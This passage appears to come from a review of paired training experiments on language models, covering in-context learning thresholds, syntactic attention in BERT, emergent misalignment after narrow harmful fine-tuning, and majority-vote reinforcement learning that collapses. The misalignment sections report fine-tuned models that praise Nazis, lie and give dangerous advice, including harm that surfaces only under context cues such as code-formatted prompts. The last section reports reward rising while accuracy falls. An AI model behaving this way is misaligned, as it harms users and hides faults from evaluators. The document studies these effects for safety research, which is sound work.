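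A one-dimensional case shows the difference. Suppose the training tasks are w = 1 and w = −1, a new task has w = 0.4, and σ² is 0.25. After one example with x = 1 and y = 0.4, dMMSE estimates w as 0.92 and ridge estimates it as 0.32. After four such examples, the estimates are 1.00 and 0.38. More examples like these move the dMMSE estimate closer to 1, even though the true value is 0.4.

Transformers trained on few tasks behaved like dMMSE and did poorly on new tasks. Those trained on many tasks behaved like ridge regression, even though dMMSE would have given a lower training loss. When every model trained on the same amount of data, behavior shifted gradually from dMMSE to ridge regression as the number of tasks increased, starting at around 64 tasks.

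To locate a threshold in this gradual change, Raventós and colleagues gave the models more sequences without adding tasks. The extra sequences moved the predictions away from ridge regression when the number of tasks was below the threshold, and toward ridge regression when it was above. The direction changed between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), whether the extra sequences came from larger batches or more training steps. In a smaller transformer, the threshold was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks.

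Adding sequences also controls for repetition. The main model trained on 128 million sequences, which is 2 million per task with 64 tasks but only about 3,900 per task with 2¹⁵. Models trained on many tasks might therefore have behaved like ridge regression only because they had seen each task too rarely to memorize it. If so, more repetition should have pushed them toward dMMSE, but above the threshold it pushed them away from it.

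Another possibility is that models above the threshold would switch to dMMSE with enough training. Below it, small models often approached ridge regression first and then moved away, much as in-context learning faded in the character experiments. For up to 2¹⁰ tasks, the move away began about 1.4 times later with each doubling of M. With more tasks, it didn't appear even when training lasted four times as long. This abrupt change is evidence against a steadily growing delay, though a much later switch remains possible. The change also came slightly below the small model's threshold of 2¹¹ to 2¹² tasks, so the two ways of locating it don't agree exactly.

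The threshold depends on other settings too. Stronger weight decay lowered it but reduced accuracy, while extra layers or width raised it in small models. Two models trained on the same number of tasks could therefore use different methods if their weight decay differs.

In weight space, models trained on many tasks lay in the same low-loss region as models trained on unlimited tasks, but large loss barriers separated the unlimited-task models from those trained on fewer than 2¹³ tasks. This suggests that the two groups found different solutions, but it doesn't show how either computes its answer. Nguyen and Reddy's theory about the learning speeds of subcircuits may also explain this threshold.

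### Syntax in attention

BERT is a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads link grammatically related words, such as an adjective and its noun. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023). The structure appeared abruptly during a steep drop in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Soon afterward, the model became much better at BLiMP, the benchmark of grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs. Both jumps also appeared in continuous measures.

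To find out whether the attention structure matters for learning grammar, the researchers added a term to the training loss:

L = L_MLM + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

L_MLM is the ordinary loss, the sum covers pairs of grammatically linked words, and γ measures the strongest attention between them. A positive λ suppresses this attention and a negative λ promotes it. The control omitted the added term, and each version had three seeds.

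| Syntactic attention | Loss at 100,000 steps | BLiMP at 100,000 steps | Loss at 300,000 steps | BLiMP at 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added term | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

Suppression prevented the jump in syntactic attention and lowered the grammar scores. Promotion strengthened syntactic attention but didn't clearly improve grammar, and it made the model much worse at predicting words. BERT seems to need some syntactic attention to learn grammar well, but more isn't necessarily better. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between syntactic attention and grammar scores across 25 ordinary BERT runs with different seeds, possibly because all the runs had enough syntactic attention that the remaining differences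 didn't matter much.

The results depended heavily on when suppression ended. Suppressed models had an earlier drop in loss, at about 6,000 steps, apparently because they learned to use more distant words. When suppression ended at 3,000 steps, syntactic attention appeared sooner and more strongly than in the control, and the loss was slightly lower at 100,000 steps, though that advantage disappeared by 300,000. Ending suppression during the early drop produced the worst models, and when suppression lasted longer, syntactic attention never jumped. A researcher who tried only one end point could easily reach the wrong conclusion about the setting.

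The penalty also reduced attention to nearby words in general, and grammatically related words are often close together. Chen and colleagues accept that something closely associated with syntactic attention may be what matters. A control that penalized attention to grammatically unrelated words at the same distances would help separate the effect of grammar from that of closeness.

Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, varied the amount of data instead. They trained small BERT models on fixed datasets of different sizes, with five runs at each size, and kept the checkpoint from each run with the lowest loss on held-out text. Syntactic attention emerged sharply over a particular range of dataset sizes. In ordinary training, a model that trains for longer usually also sees more data, so either could explain a sudden change. These experiments suggest that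 the amount of data matters in its own right. But models with less data probably start to overfit sooner, so the selected checkpoints may also differ in training time.

Catteau and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating the best solution for a given amount of data in a simplified attention model, without following the training. As the number of sequences grew relative to the size of each token's vector, the heads began to specialize at a sharp phase transition. The calculation depends on an assumption from statistical physics that they supported with simulations but didn't prove.

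They also found that heads can differ without specializing usefully. With little data and weak regularization, the heads diverged by fitting random quirks of the training set. If one model of a pair has distinct heads and the other has nearly identical ones, a researcher still needs to check whether the distinct heads respond to real features of new data.

### Why two checkpoints make a weaker pair

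When loss drops suddenly, researchers can compare checkpoints from just before and just after the drop, which takes less compute than training two models. Checkpoints from the same run usually share more of their internal coordinates than independently trained models do. But as with a model before and after fine-tuning, the checkpoints also differ in everything else the model learned between them.

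A model can change a lot between checkpoints taken before and after a sudden improvement. The jump in in-context learning that Olsson and colleagues studied took place over about 2.5 billion tokens. During BERT's drop in loss, the model got better at predicting words from contexts of many lengths, and at other language tasks after fine-tuning. Comparing the checkpoints from before and after the drop can't show which of these improvements depended on syntactic attention.

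Two runs on either side of a threshold avoid most of this problem, because a researcher can compare them after the same amount of training. Checkpoints from both runs are more useful still. Let Z(t, λ) be an internal measure at step t, and suppose that a mechanism forms between t₁ and t₂ at λ₂ but not at λ₁. The change specific to the run with the mechanism is

[Z(t₂, λ₂) − Z(t₁, λ₂)] − [Z(t₂, λ₁) − Z(t₁, λ₁)].

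Economists call this a difference in differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the overall size of the weights grows from 40 to 52 in the run that forms induction heads and from 40 to 50 in the run that doesn't. The first run's checkpoints differ by 12, but 10 of that growth also occurs in the second run. The remaining 2 could still be noise, so sibling runs are necessary here too.

Research on human reading shows how checkpoints can mislead. The probabilities a language model gives to words help predict how long people take to read them. These predictions improve early in training and then often get worse. Earlier research placed the turning point at about 2 billion training tokens. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) noticed that induction heads and syntactic attention emerge in Pythia models at about the same point. Either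 the amount of training text or the new heads could therefore explain the decline.

Checkpoints from the Pythia models alone couldn't separate these explanations, so they also trained small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes, which changed the number of tokens at which the heads emerged. In some of these models, the heads emerged at around 64 million tokens. On three of the four sets of reading data, the turning point moved with the heads rather than staying at 2 billion tokens.

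When Aoyama and Wilcox removed heads one at a time from trained models, they found mixed evidence that the new heads directly make the predictions of reading time worse. In one Pythia model, removing heads with strong induction behavior tended to improve the predictions, but this didn't hold across models and checkpoints. Suppressing the heads' formation during training did reduce the later decline. They conclude that the transition changes what the model learns afterward, although their regularizer may have had other effects, as the penalty on BERT did.

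Comparing two runs has the same weakness as comparing two checkpoints if one run merely learns more slowly. An ordinary two-layer model, for example, may merely learn more slowly than one with smeared keys. Comparing the two models again after both have formed induction heads would show which differences last.

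## Narrow and broad misalignment in fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning suits minimal pairs because both runs can start from the same finished chat model. A well-studied example is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow domain starts to behave harmfully across many domains.

Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code also led it to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). Other researchers have since produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports.

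Most studies measure emergent misalignment with a small set of open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and collect many answers to each. Another language model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excludes nonsensical answers.

### Harmful only about medicine

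Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025; ICLR 2026) studied why a model fine-tuned only on bad medical advice becomes harmful in general. They needed a comparison model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally, which was hard to make.

Mixing in good advice from other domains didn't produce a model that was misaligned only in medicine. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. At a ratio of 1 to 12, it was no longer broadly misaligned, but it also gave almost no bad medical advice. Repeating a handful of examples many times did produce narrowly misaligned models, but they gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

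A KL penalty worked much better. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If p is the original chat model's distribution over the next token t and q is the fine-tuned model's, one form of it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) ln[p(t)/q(t)],

which is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The team generated good and bad advice in other domains, such as finance, and trained the model to minimize

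L = L_medical + λ · KL_other.

L_medical is the ordinary loss on the bad medical advice, KL_other is the divergence from the chat model on the advice from other domains, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The model could therefore change freely on medical questions but not in other domains.

| Training | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 examples of bad medical advice | about 60% | about 40% |
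| Bad medical advice and good advice from other domains, 1 to 12 | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with a KL penalty on other domains | up to 65% | 0% |

The penalized model learned to give bad medical advice at least as well as the other one, so it hadn't simply learned less of everything. The team made three such pairs, all by changing layer 24 of a 48-layer model. One pair used a directly trained steering vector, another used a rank-1 LoRA adapter, and the third used a rank-32 LoRA adapter.

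### Loss, noise and continued training

To compare the narrow and broad solutions, the team scaled each one's learned parameters by a range of factors and measured the loss on the bad medical advice at each scale. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger parameter norm to reach their lowest loss. Even at its best norm, the narrow solution in each pair had a higher loss than the broad one.

Part of this result follows from the design. Training the broad model minimized only the medical loss, while training the narrow model also had to reduce the penalty, so the narrow model's medical loss should be at least as high. But the medical loss depends only on medical questions, so a model that behaved badly on those and normally elsewhere could in principle have matched the broad model's loss. The gap suggests that limiting the harm to medicine makes a model fit the medical data less well.

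One possible reason is that a narrow model has to recognize a question as medical before it gives bad advice. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so rare failures can raise the average loss substantially. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the broad model always gives the harmful token a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. The narrow model gives it 0.6 in nine cases out of ten, but only 0.01 in the tenth, when it fails to recognize the topic. Its average probability is higher, at 0.54, but its average loss is also higher, at 0.92. However, chat models are very good at recognizing medical questions, and a narrow model could treat the doubtful ones as medical, which weakens this explanation.

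The second comparison tested how well each solution withstood noise. The team replaced the learned parameters x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²)x + εy,

where y is random noise at right angles to x. If y has the same length as x, so does x′, because the squares of the two coefficients add up to 1. At ε = 0.6, for example, x′ = 0.8x + 0.6y. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the broad one, in all three kinds of pair.

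This test may exaggerate the difference. The noise grows in proportion to the length of x, and the narrow solutions tend to be longer, so they may have received more noise in absolute terms. Adding the same absolute amount of noise to both models would show how much this affects the result.

Finally, the team removed the penalty from the narrow models and continued training, and both the steering vectors and the adapters returned to broad misalignment. Adding the penalty to a broadly misaligned model eventually made its misalignment narrow. In both cases, the model moved toward the solution that its current loss favored. The return to broad misalignment therefore shows that the narrow solution is not stable under the medical loss alone, but it is not separate evidence of a special tendency toward general harm.

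The broad solutions also diverged about twice as far from the chat model as the narrow ones, even on medical questions. Researchers comparing the models' internals could easily mistake this larger overall change for the cause of the broad misalignment. A useful control would be to scale down the broad solution until its divergence on medical questions matched the narrow one's, then check whether it still gave harmful answers on other subjects.

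### When 0% hides a partial change

Some models trained with lower penalty weights also gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but scaling up their learned parameters made them broadly misaligned. The penalty had weakened the tendency toward general harm without removing it. Scaling up did not produce broad misalignment in models trained with higher penalty weights, so scaling alone is unlikely to be the cause.

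A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose g measures how strongly an adapter pushes a model toward general harm, and harmful answers appear only when g exceeds 1. Without a penalty g is 1.2, with a small penalty it is 0.7, and with a large penalty it is 0. Both penalized models give harmful answers 0% of the time. Doubling the adapter's strength raises g to 1.4 in the small-penalty model, which is enough to produce harmful answers, but leaves it at 0 in the large-penalty model.

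A researcher who looked only at behavior would place the threshold between no penalty and the small penalty. But those two models would differ mainly in how strongly they had learned the same tendency. The model with the large penalty would make a better comparison, because it may lack the tendency altogether.

This problem resembles the metric artifacts that make smooth progress look sudden, but a finer score may not solve it if all the answers are harmless. One remedy is to record the smallest scaling factor at which misaligned answers appear, which in the example is 1/g, or about 1.4 for the small penalty. Another is to compare the probabilities that a model gives to prewritten misaligned and aligned answers, as *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) does. This measure can change even when the model never writes a misaligned answer.

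Test questions can also fail to bring out harmful behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat data, with at least three seeds per mixture. On the standard questions, models trained on up to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. But when the models were told to answer in the form of a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rate was 22.3% for those trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for those trained on 90%.

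The same pattern appeared with recipes. A model trained on 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% harmless recipes without fish gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The threshold can also depend on the question. For some questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and declined as the share rose further, a result that held with six seeds at the key mixtures.

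Scaling up an adapter reveals a tendency that is too weak to affect the answers, while adding cues to the prompt reveals one that depends on the context. The narrow medical models passed the scaling test, but it would also be worth asking them the general questions with medical details added, such as how to make a quick buck in a hospital.

### Separating the penalty from its data

Adding the KL penalty changed two things, because it also brought in text from other domains. Keeping the text but setting the penalty weight to zero doesn't separate the two changes, since the text then has no effect on training. Two control runs would help. One would apply the penalty to the medical examples, which adds no new text. The other would train normally on harmless text from other domains, without a penalty.

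Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tried both approaches but used different data than Soligo, Turner and colleagues did. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on bad medical advice and took the harmless text from a general instruction-following dataset. For the last row of the table, the original chat model wrote the answers in the added data.

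| Change to the training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to medical questions | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 51.7% | 11.2% |
| KL penalty on the medical data, weight 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% | 4.3% |
| KL penalty on the medical data, weight 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% | 2.9% |
| KL penalty on the medical data, weight 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% | 0.5% |
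| KL penalty on the medical data, weight 0.3 | 0.0% | 6.6% | 0.3% |
| 5% added harmless data | 4.4% | 52.0% | 13.3% |
| 50% added harmless data | 0.5% | 50.8% | 29.6% |
| 5% added data with the chat model's own answers | 4.9% | 52.2% | 12.7% |

Without added harmless text from other domains, a weak penalty halved broad misalignment and left the bad medical advice intact, but a penalty strong enough to eliminate broad misalignment also eliminated most of the bad medical advice. At a weight of 0.1, the penalty also stopped the model from learning a harmless task in which plus and times signs swap meanings, lowering accuracy from 30% to 0%. Adding the harmless text removed most of the broad misalignment with almost no effect on the medical answers. This suggests that the added text was a large part of how Soligo, Turner and colleagues separated narrow from broad misalignment.

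The two control arms overlap more than they seem to. If the chat model writes the answers y in the added data, the expected loss on them is

E[−ln q(y)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q),

where H(p) is the entropy of the chat model's answers and doesn't change during training. Training on these answers therefore has the same aim as a KL penalty on the same prompts. The more important choice may be where the model has to stay unchanged, rather than which term in the loss keeps it there.

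The finding that added data helped also seems to conflict with the earlier failure to dilute bad medical advice. The two studies used different models, adapters and added text, and any of these could explain the different results. Model size may matter, since with 5% added data, 11.3% of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's general answers were misaligned, compared with 4.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences in the table may be noise. The best test would use the same model and texts for both arms, with several seeds.

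### Switching between bad and good advice

If broad misalignment corresponds to a particular change in the weights, that change should return each time the behavior does. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Emergent Mirage* by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. They also tried the opposite order.

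They reproduced emergent misalignment but doubted one explanation of it. In their account, earlier work by Turner and colleagues had found a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned models, along with a sudden rotation of the adapter's weights. To look for such a rotation, Rao and colleagues took the adapter's weight vector v at step t and computed

cos(v_{t−5} − v_t, v_{t+5} − v_t).

The result is −1 if the vector is moving in a straight line and +1 if it has reversed direction. Steps in unrelated directions give a value near 0.

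With a single adapter, this measure spiked at about step 200 of the first phase. The spike did not recur in the later phases, where the measure rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. Rao and colleagues also saw no link between the spike and the rate of misaligned answers. A sudden rotation is therefore not a reliable sign that a model is becoming misaligned.

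The evidence about the first phase is weaker. According to the captions, the spike comes from the single-adapter setup, while the misalignment rates that they compare it with come from a setup with adapters throughout the model. The two setups aren't a minimal pair:

| Setting | Single adapter | Adapters throughout the model |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 | 32 |
| Scaling factor α | 256 | 64 |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.00001 |
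| Where the adapters are | One place | All target modules |

Ordinary LoRA multiplies the adapter's output by α divided by the rank. This factor is 256 in the first setup and 2 in the second, so a rotation in one setup could easily happen at a different step from a behavior change in the other. Rao and colleagues report no repeat runs with new seeds, so the spike might not appear at step 200 again even in the same setup.

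Soligo, Turner and colleagues trained steering vectors that produced broad misalignment without the transition seen in adapters. This result independently supports Rao and colleagues' doubts. Soligo's team suspects that the transition comes from learning several components together. If so, the transition reflects how an adapter learns rather than what makes a model harmful.

#### Longer answers looked like better alignment

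The switching experiments at first suggested that emergent misalignment was extremely shallow. Misaligned models seemed to become aligned again after only 40 safe examples, and they stayed aligned when Rao and colleagues switched back to the risky advice.

The safe answers turned out to be much longer than the risky ones. With the lengths matched, the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared, and a realigned model could become misaligned again. Switching from risky to safe data had changed both the advice and the length of the answers, and much of the effect had come from the length.

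They didn't establish how length had this effect. Length may have acted as a cue, as the fishing trip did for the model trained on poisonous recipes. In the output comparison described earlier, a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice wrote much shorter answers than the original model. Long safe answers might therefore have brought back the original model's style and, with it, its behavior. Longer answers also give a model more tokens to learn from.

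Training models on all four combinations of risky or safe advice and short or long answers would separate the effects of the two factors. If long risky answers also reduced misalignment, length would have an effect of its own. If only long safe answers reduced it, the effect would depend on the combination.

### Other solutions and other prompts

If several solutions fit the harmful data equally well, a different path through training might lead to a less harmful one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) searched for such a solution by varying the learning-rate schedule. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using schedules in which the learning rate fell smoothly, restarted partway or repeatedly rose and fell.

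They looked for pairs in which the run with the lower training loss also had the better alignment score, and recorded the largest such difference. With 24 questions from a set about harmful behavior, the difference was 14.4 points out of 100. It fell to 4.1 with 100 questions and 1.5 with all 320. Some solutions had looked safer mostly because of noise, which a search for the largest difference tends to exaggerate.

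This result fits the finding that narrow solutions have a higher loss on the harmful data, since a search restricted to runs with an equal or lower loss would be unlikely to find them. But Zhang and colleagues searched with only one model and one dataset, and changing the schedule is a fairly weak way to push training toward a different solution, much less direct than a KL penalty.

Broad misalignment also affects some prompts more than others. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that they could partly predict before fine-tuning which prompts would get harmful answers afterward. For each of 822 prompts, they measured the distance between its activations in the original model and the average activation on the fine-tuning prompts. The closer a prompt was to the fine-tuning data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. The average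 rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, so the correlation would be lower for individual prompts. They also reported the layer with the strongest correlation, though the pattern appeared in many layers. Another concern is that open-ended prompts leave more room for harmful answers and tend to be closer to the datasets of bad advice. This doesn't seem to explain the result for insecure code, since open-ended prompts were not much closer to that dataset.

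Li and colleagues also changed the format of the training data while keeping its content. For example, they rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice. Training on the rewritten data produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. The harmful content is nearly the same in both runs, so a result for "bad medical advice" may depend on the form of the advice as much as on its subject.

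They take the link with distance as evidence against the idea that fine-tuning gives a model a general "evil persona". When they instead told the original models to act evil, the average correlation was only −0.08. But the correlation varied widely between models. For Olmo 3.1, it was −0.66 with the evil prompt and −0.65 after fine-tuning, so the argument is weaker than the averages suggest, at least for that model.

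### What is settled about the cause

Emergent misalignment is well established. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets that produce it. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with harmless answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misaligned behavior, so the harmful answers were responsible, rather than fine-tuning in general.

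The exact rates are much less certain, because they depend on the judge, the score cutoffs and the choice of questions. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of behavior separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery of the user. Models with nearly equal rates on the usual questions sometimes differed a lot in these behaviors. Two models that both score 40% may therefore be misaligned in different ways, and an explanation for one may not fit the other.

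Domingues and colleagues describe the cause as "contested", partly because researchers have tested the competing explanations on different models and data. For bad medical advice, there is good evidence that broad solutions fit the harmful data better than narrow ones, but this doesn't explain why general harm is so easy for a model to learn.

It is also unclear how far different cases share a mechanism. Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. In each model, they ranked the attention heads by how far each one moved the original model's activations in a direction associated with misalignment. Three heads were among the top five in all three models. They then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model:

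| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers before | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers stayed coherent, so the replacement didn't simply break the models. However, the test used only nine prompts, and all three datasets consist of advice.

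Whether models share a mechanism for misalignment may depend on whether their training data have a similar form. Li and colleagues found that the directions associated with misalignment were similar in Olmo models trained on medical advice and on financial advice, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, but unrelated in models trained on medical advice and on insecure code (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised them to 15.3%. These results make a shared mechanism plausible for similar kinds of advice, but they are evidence against a single direction that accounts for misalignment across all datasets.

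Comparing the narrow and broad medical models allows a more specific test than comparing either with the original model, which would also reveal differences caused by the fine-tuning topic. A researcher could copy the outputs of the suspected heads from the broad model into the narrow one. If the narrow model then gave misaligned answers on other subjects while its medical answers stayed the same, the heads would probably be part of what spreads the misalignment beyond medicine.

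## Collapse and reward hacking in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts, so every update changes the data it learns from next. Two runs therefore stop sharing data as soon as their answers differ, whereas two supervised runs can see the same examples throughout.

This feedback can turn a small difference between models into a large one. Suppose one model answers "yes" to a question 52% of the time and another 48% of the time, and training rewards whichever answer is more common among a model's own samples. On average, the first model will drift toward always answering "yes" and the second toward never saying it.

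The feedback also makes a minimal pair harder to interpret, because the setting may act mainly by changing the data each model produces. One control is to train both models on the same recorded answers. If they behave alike, the difference in data probably caused most of the original difference in behavior.

### Majority votes on few and many problems

Reinforcement learning usually needs some way to check answers. Some researchers instead reward answers that match the majority answer among the model's own samples. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) reports that with this method, accuracy on math problems at first rises about as much as it does with real answer keys, but later falls while the majority-vote reward keeps rising.

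Whether this happened depended on the number of training problems. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets drawn from about 17,000 math problems. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but reward and accuracy diverged with 512 or more. They ran three seeds at each of these three sizes. All the runs with 512 problems collapsed and none of the runs with 32 did, so the contrast is unlikely to be due to luck.

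Repetition is a possible confound. Every run lasted 600 steps of 32 problems each, so the model trained on each problem 600 times in the smallest subset, about 38 times in the subset of 512, and about once in the largest. Giving every problem the same number of repetitions would remove this difference, but the runs on larger subsets would then take more steps. As with batch size, it makes sense to do both comparisons.

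He and colleagues suggest that a small dataset causes only local overfitting. As evidence, the model trained on 512 problems moved about twice as far from the original, in KL divergence, as the one trained on 32. But this doesn't explain why a larger dataset makes accuracy collapse. When they trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, its preferred answer switched between right and wrong in only three cases. If the problems didn't affect each other, training on many of them should mostly make the model more confident in the answers it already preferred.

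### How a majority vote changes one answer

Ding explains the collapse with a setup simple enough to solve mathematically. It starts with one problem that has two possible answers, + and −. Let p be the probability that the model answers +, and let z = ln[p/(1 − p)] be the logit of p. The model samples three answers, and each one that agrees with the majority earns a reward of 1.

In the simplest policy-gradient method, a rewarded + pushes z up by 1 − p, and a rewarded − pushes it down by p. The update is the average over the three samples:

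| Number of + answers | Probability | Change in z |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | p³ | 1 − p |
| 2 | 3p²(1 − p) | ⅔(1 − p) |
| 1 | 3p(1 − p)² | −⅔p |
| 0 | (1 − p)³ | −p |

Multiplying each change by its probability and adding them up gives the average push, or drift. The two middle rows cancel, which leaves

F = p³(1 − p) − p(1 − p)³ = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The drift is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below, so whichever answer the model is already more likely to give becomes even more likely.

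When problems share weights, the slope of F matters as well. Since dp/dz = p(1 − p), the slope with respect to z is

F′ = p(1 − p)[½ − 6(p − ½)²].

It is positive when p is between about 0.21 and 0.79, or equivalently when |z| < ln(2 + √3) ≈ 1.317. Inside this window, a small push toward + makes the drift more positive, so the push reinforces itself. Outside it, the same push makes the drift less positive and tends to die out. F reaches its maximum, F* ≈ 0.096, at the upper edge of the window.

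### Why many problems collapse together

Now take N problems, each with its own parameter uᵢ, plus one parameter v that affects all of them:

zᵢ = uᵢ + κv.

The coupling κ (λ in Ding's notation) measures how strongly v moves each answer. In a language model, v might be a general preference for a certain number or answer format. Each uᵢ learns from only one of the N problems, but v learns from all of them. With learning rate η, the average change is

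dzᵢ/dt = (η/N) F(zᵢ) + ηκ²⟨F⟩,

where ⟨F⟩ is the average drift over all the problems.

Suppose half the problems start at z = a and the other half at z = −a. Their drifts cancel, so v stays put. Then random sampling happens to shift every logit by a small amount w toward +. The average drift becomes ½[F(a + w) − F(a − w)] ≈ F′(a)w, so

dw/dt = ηκ²F′(a)w and da/dt = (η/N) F(a).

While a is inside the window, the shared shift w grows at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of problems. It stops growing when confidence on the problems is high enough for them to leave the window. Confidence on each problem rises more slowly when there are more problems, so a larger dataset gives w more time to grow.

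Dividing the first equation by the second and integrating from the starting confidence a to the edge of the window gives the logarithm of the total growth:

Λ = κ²N ln[F*/F(a)].

For a starting confidence of 0.5, p is 0.62 and F(a) is 0.0576, so the logarithm is ln(0.0962/0.0576) = 0.514. With a coupling of 0.1 and 100 problems, Λ is 0.51 and the shift grows by a factor of 1.7. With 2,000 problems, Λ is 10.3 and the formula gives a factor of about 29,000, more than enough to flip every problem that had preferred −.

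In Ding's simulations, half the runs collapsed when Λ was about 2.64, or when the shift had grown about 14-fold. The critical number of problems in this example is therefore

N = 2.64 / (0.1² × 0.514) ≈ 514.

A logistic fit to the simulated runs gave 536. That agreement is partly expected, because the constant 2.64 also came from the simulations. Stronger evidence comes from twelve sweeps over coupling and starting confidence, in which the constant stayed between 2.1 and 3.6 while the critical number of problems ranged from 60 to 8,740. The closeness of 514 to the sizes at which Qwen became unstable is a coincidence, since Ding chose the coupling and confidence for the simulation and didn't measure them in Qwen.

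The theory predicts that models that start outside the window never collapse. Ding tested 18 combinations of settings with confident starting points, using 16 seeds for each, and the model's answer did not change on any problem. The theory can also accommodate the fixed number of steps in the Qwen experiment. On a small dataset, the problems leave the window early, but on a large one they may stay inside it for all 600 steps.

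Near the threshold, runs with identical settings can reach opposite outcomes, as also happens elsewhere. With 584 problems, random sampling decided the outcome within about the first 100 passes through the data, and the outcome did not change afterward. Finding the internal difference that decides the outcome therefore requires early checkpoints.

### Removing and restoring the shared direction

Ding then tested the explanation on a small transformer that had to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. After brief supervised training, it learned only from its own majority votes. The ordinary network often collapsed to giving the same answer to every input, which left the reward near 1 and accuracy at chance.

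To remove the shared direction, Ding changed how the network produces its output. If h(x) is the original output for input x, and x′ is the same input with its two halves swapped, the new output is

z(x) = h(x) − h(x′).

Any change that raises h equally on all inputs now cancels out. The constraint also suits the task, because swapping the halves always reverses the right answer.

Ding then restored a shared direction by adding an output bias, one trainable number that shifts every answer the same way. The strength of the bias is measured relative to how much training on a problem changes the network's answer to that problem:

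| Strength of the added bias | Runs that collapsed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 168 |
| 0.3 | 132 of 168 |
| 1 | 167 of 168 |
| 3 | 168 of 168 |

The ordinary and constrained networks aren't a minimal pair, because the constraint builds part of the task into the network and the two kinds of network had different amounts of supervised training. The runs in the table give much cleaner evidence, because only the strength of the bias changes between rows. They apply the logic of removal and restoration to training, which makes this one of the best causal tests in the literature on minimal pairs.

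The collapse comes from sharing a parameter that moves every answer the same way, not from sharing alone. In the simulations, Ding added a second shared parameter that pushed each problem toward the answer that was already most likely for it. This made collapse less likely, and once the parameter was strong enough, no run collapsed with up to 32,768 problems.

### Where the theory fails

The theory is much less successful at predicting what happens to a particular network. Ding measured the couplings in each transformer before reinforcement learning and used them to predict whether most runs would collapse at each dataset size. The predictions were right 71% of the time, while always predicting collapse would have been right 73%. The predictions were better at ranking risk, since when one run collapsed and another didn't, the collapsed run had the higher predicted risk about 87% of the time.

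Most of the errors were underestimates of the risk. One network started with almost no problems inside the window, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. This is partly because the couplings change during training. In one case, the protective coupling fell from 0.42 to 0.07 in a single pass through the data. A measurement taken before training can therefore miss the cause of a later difference.

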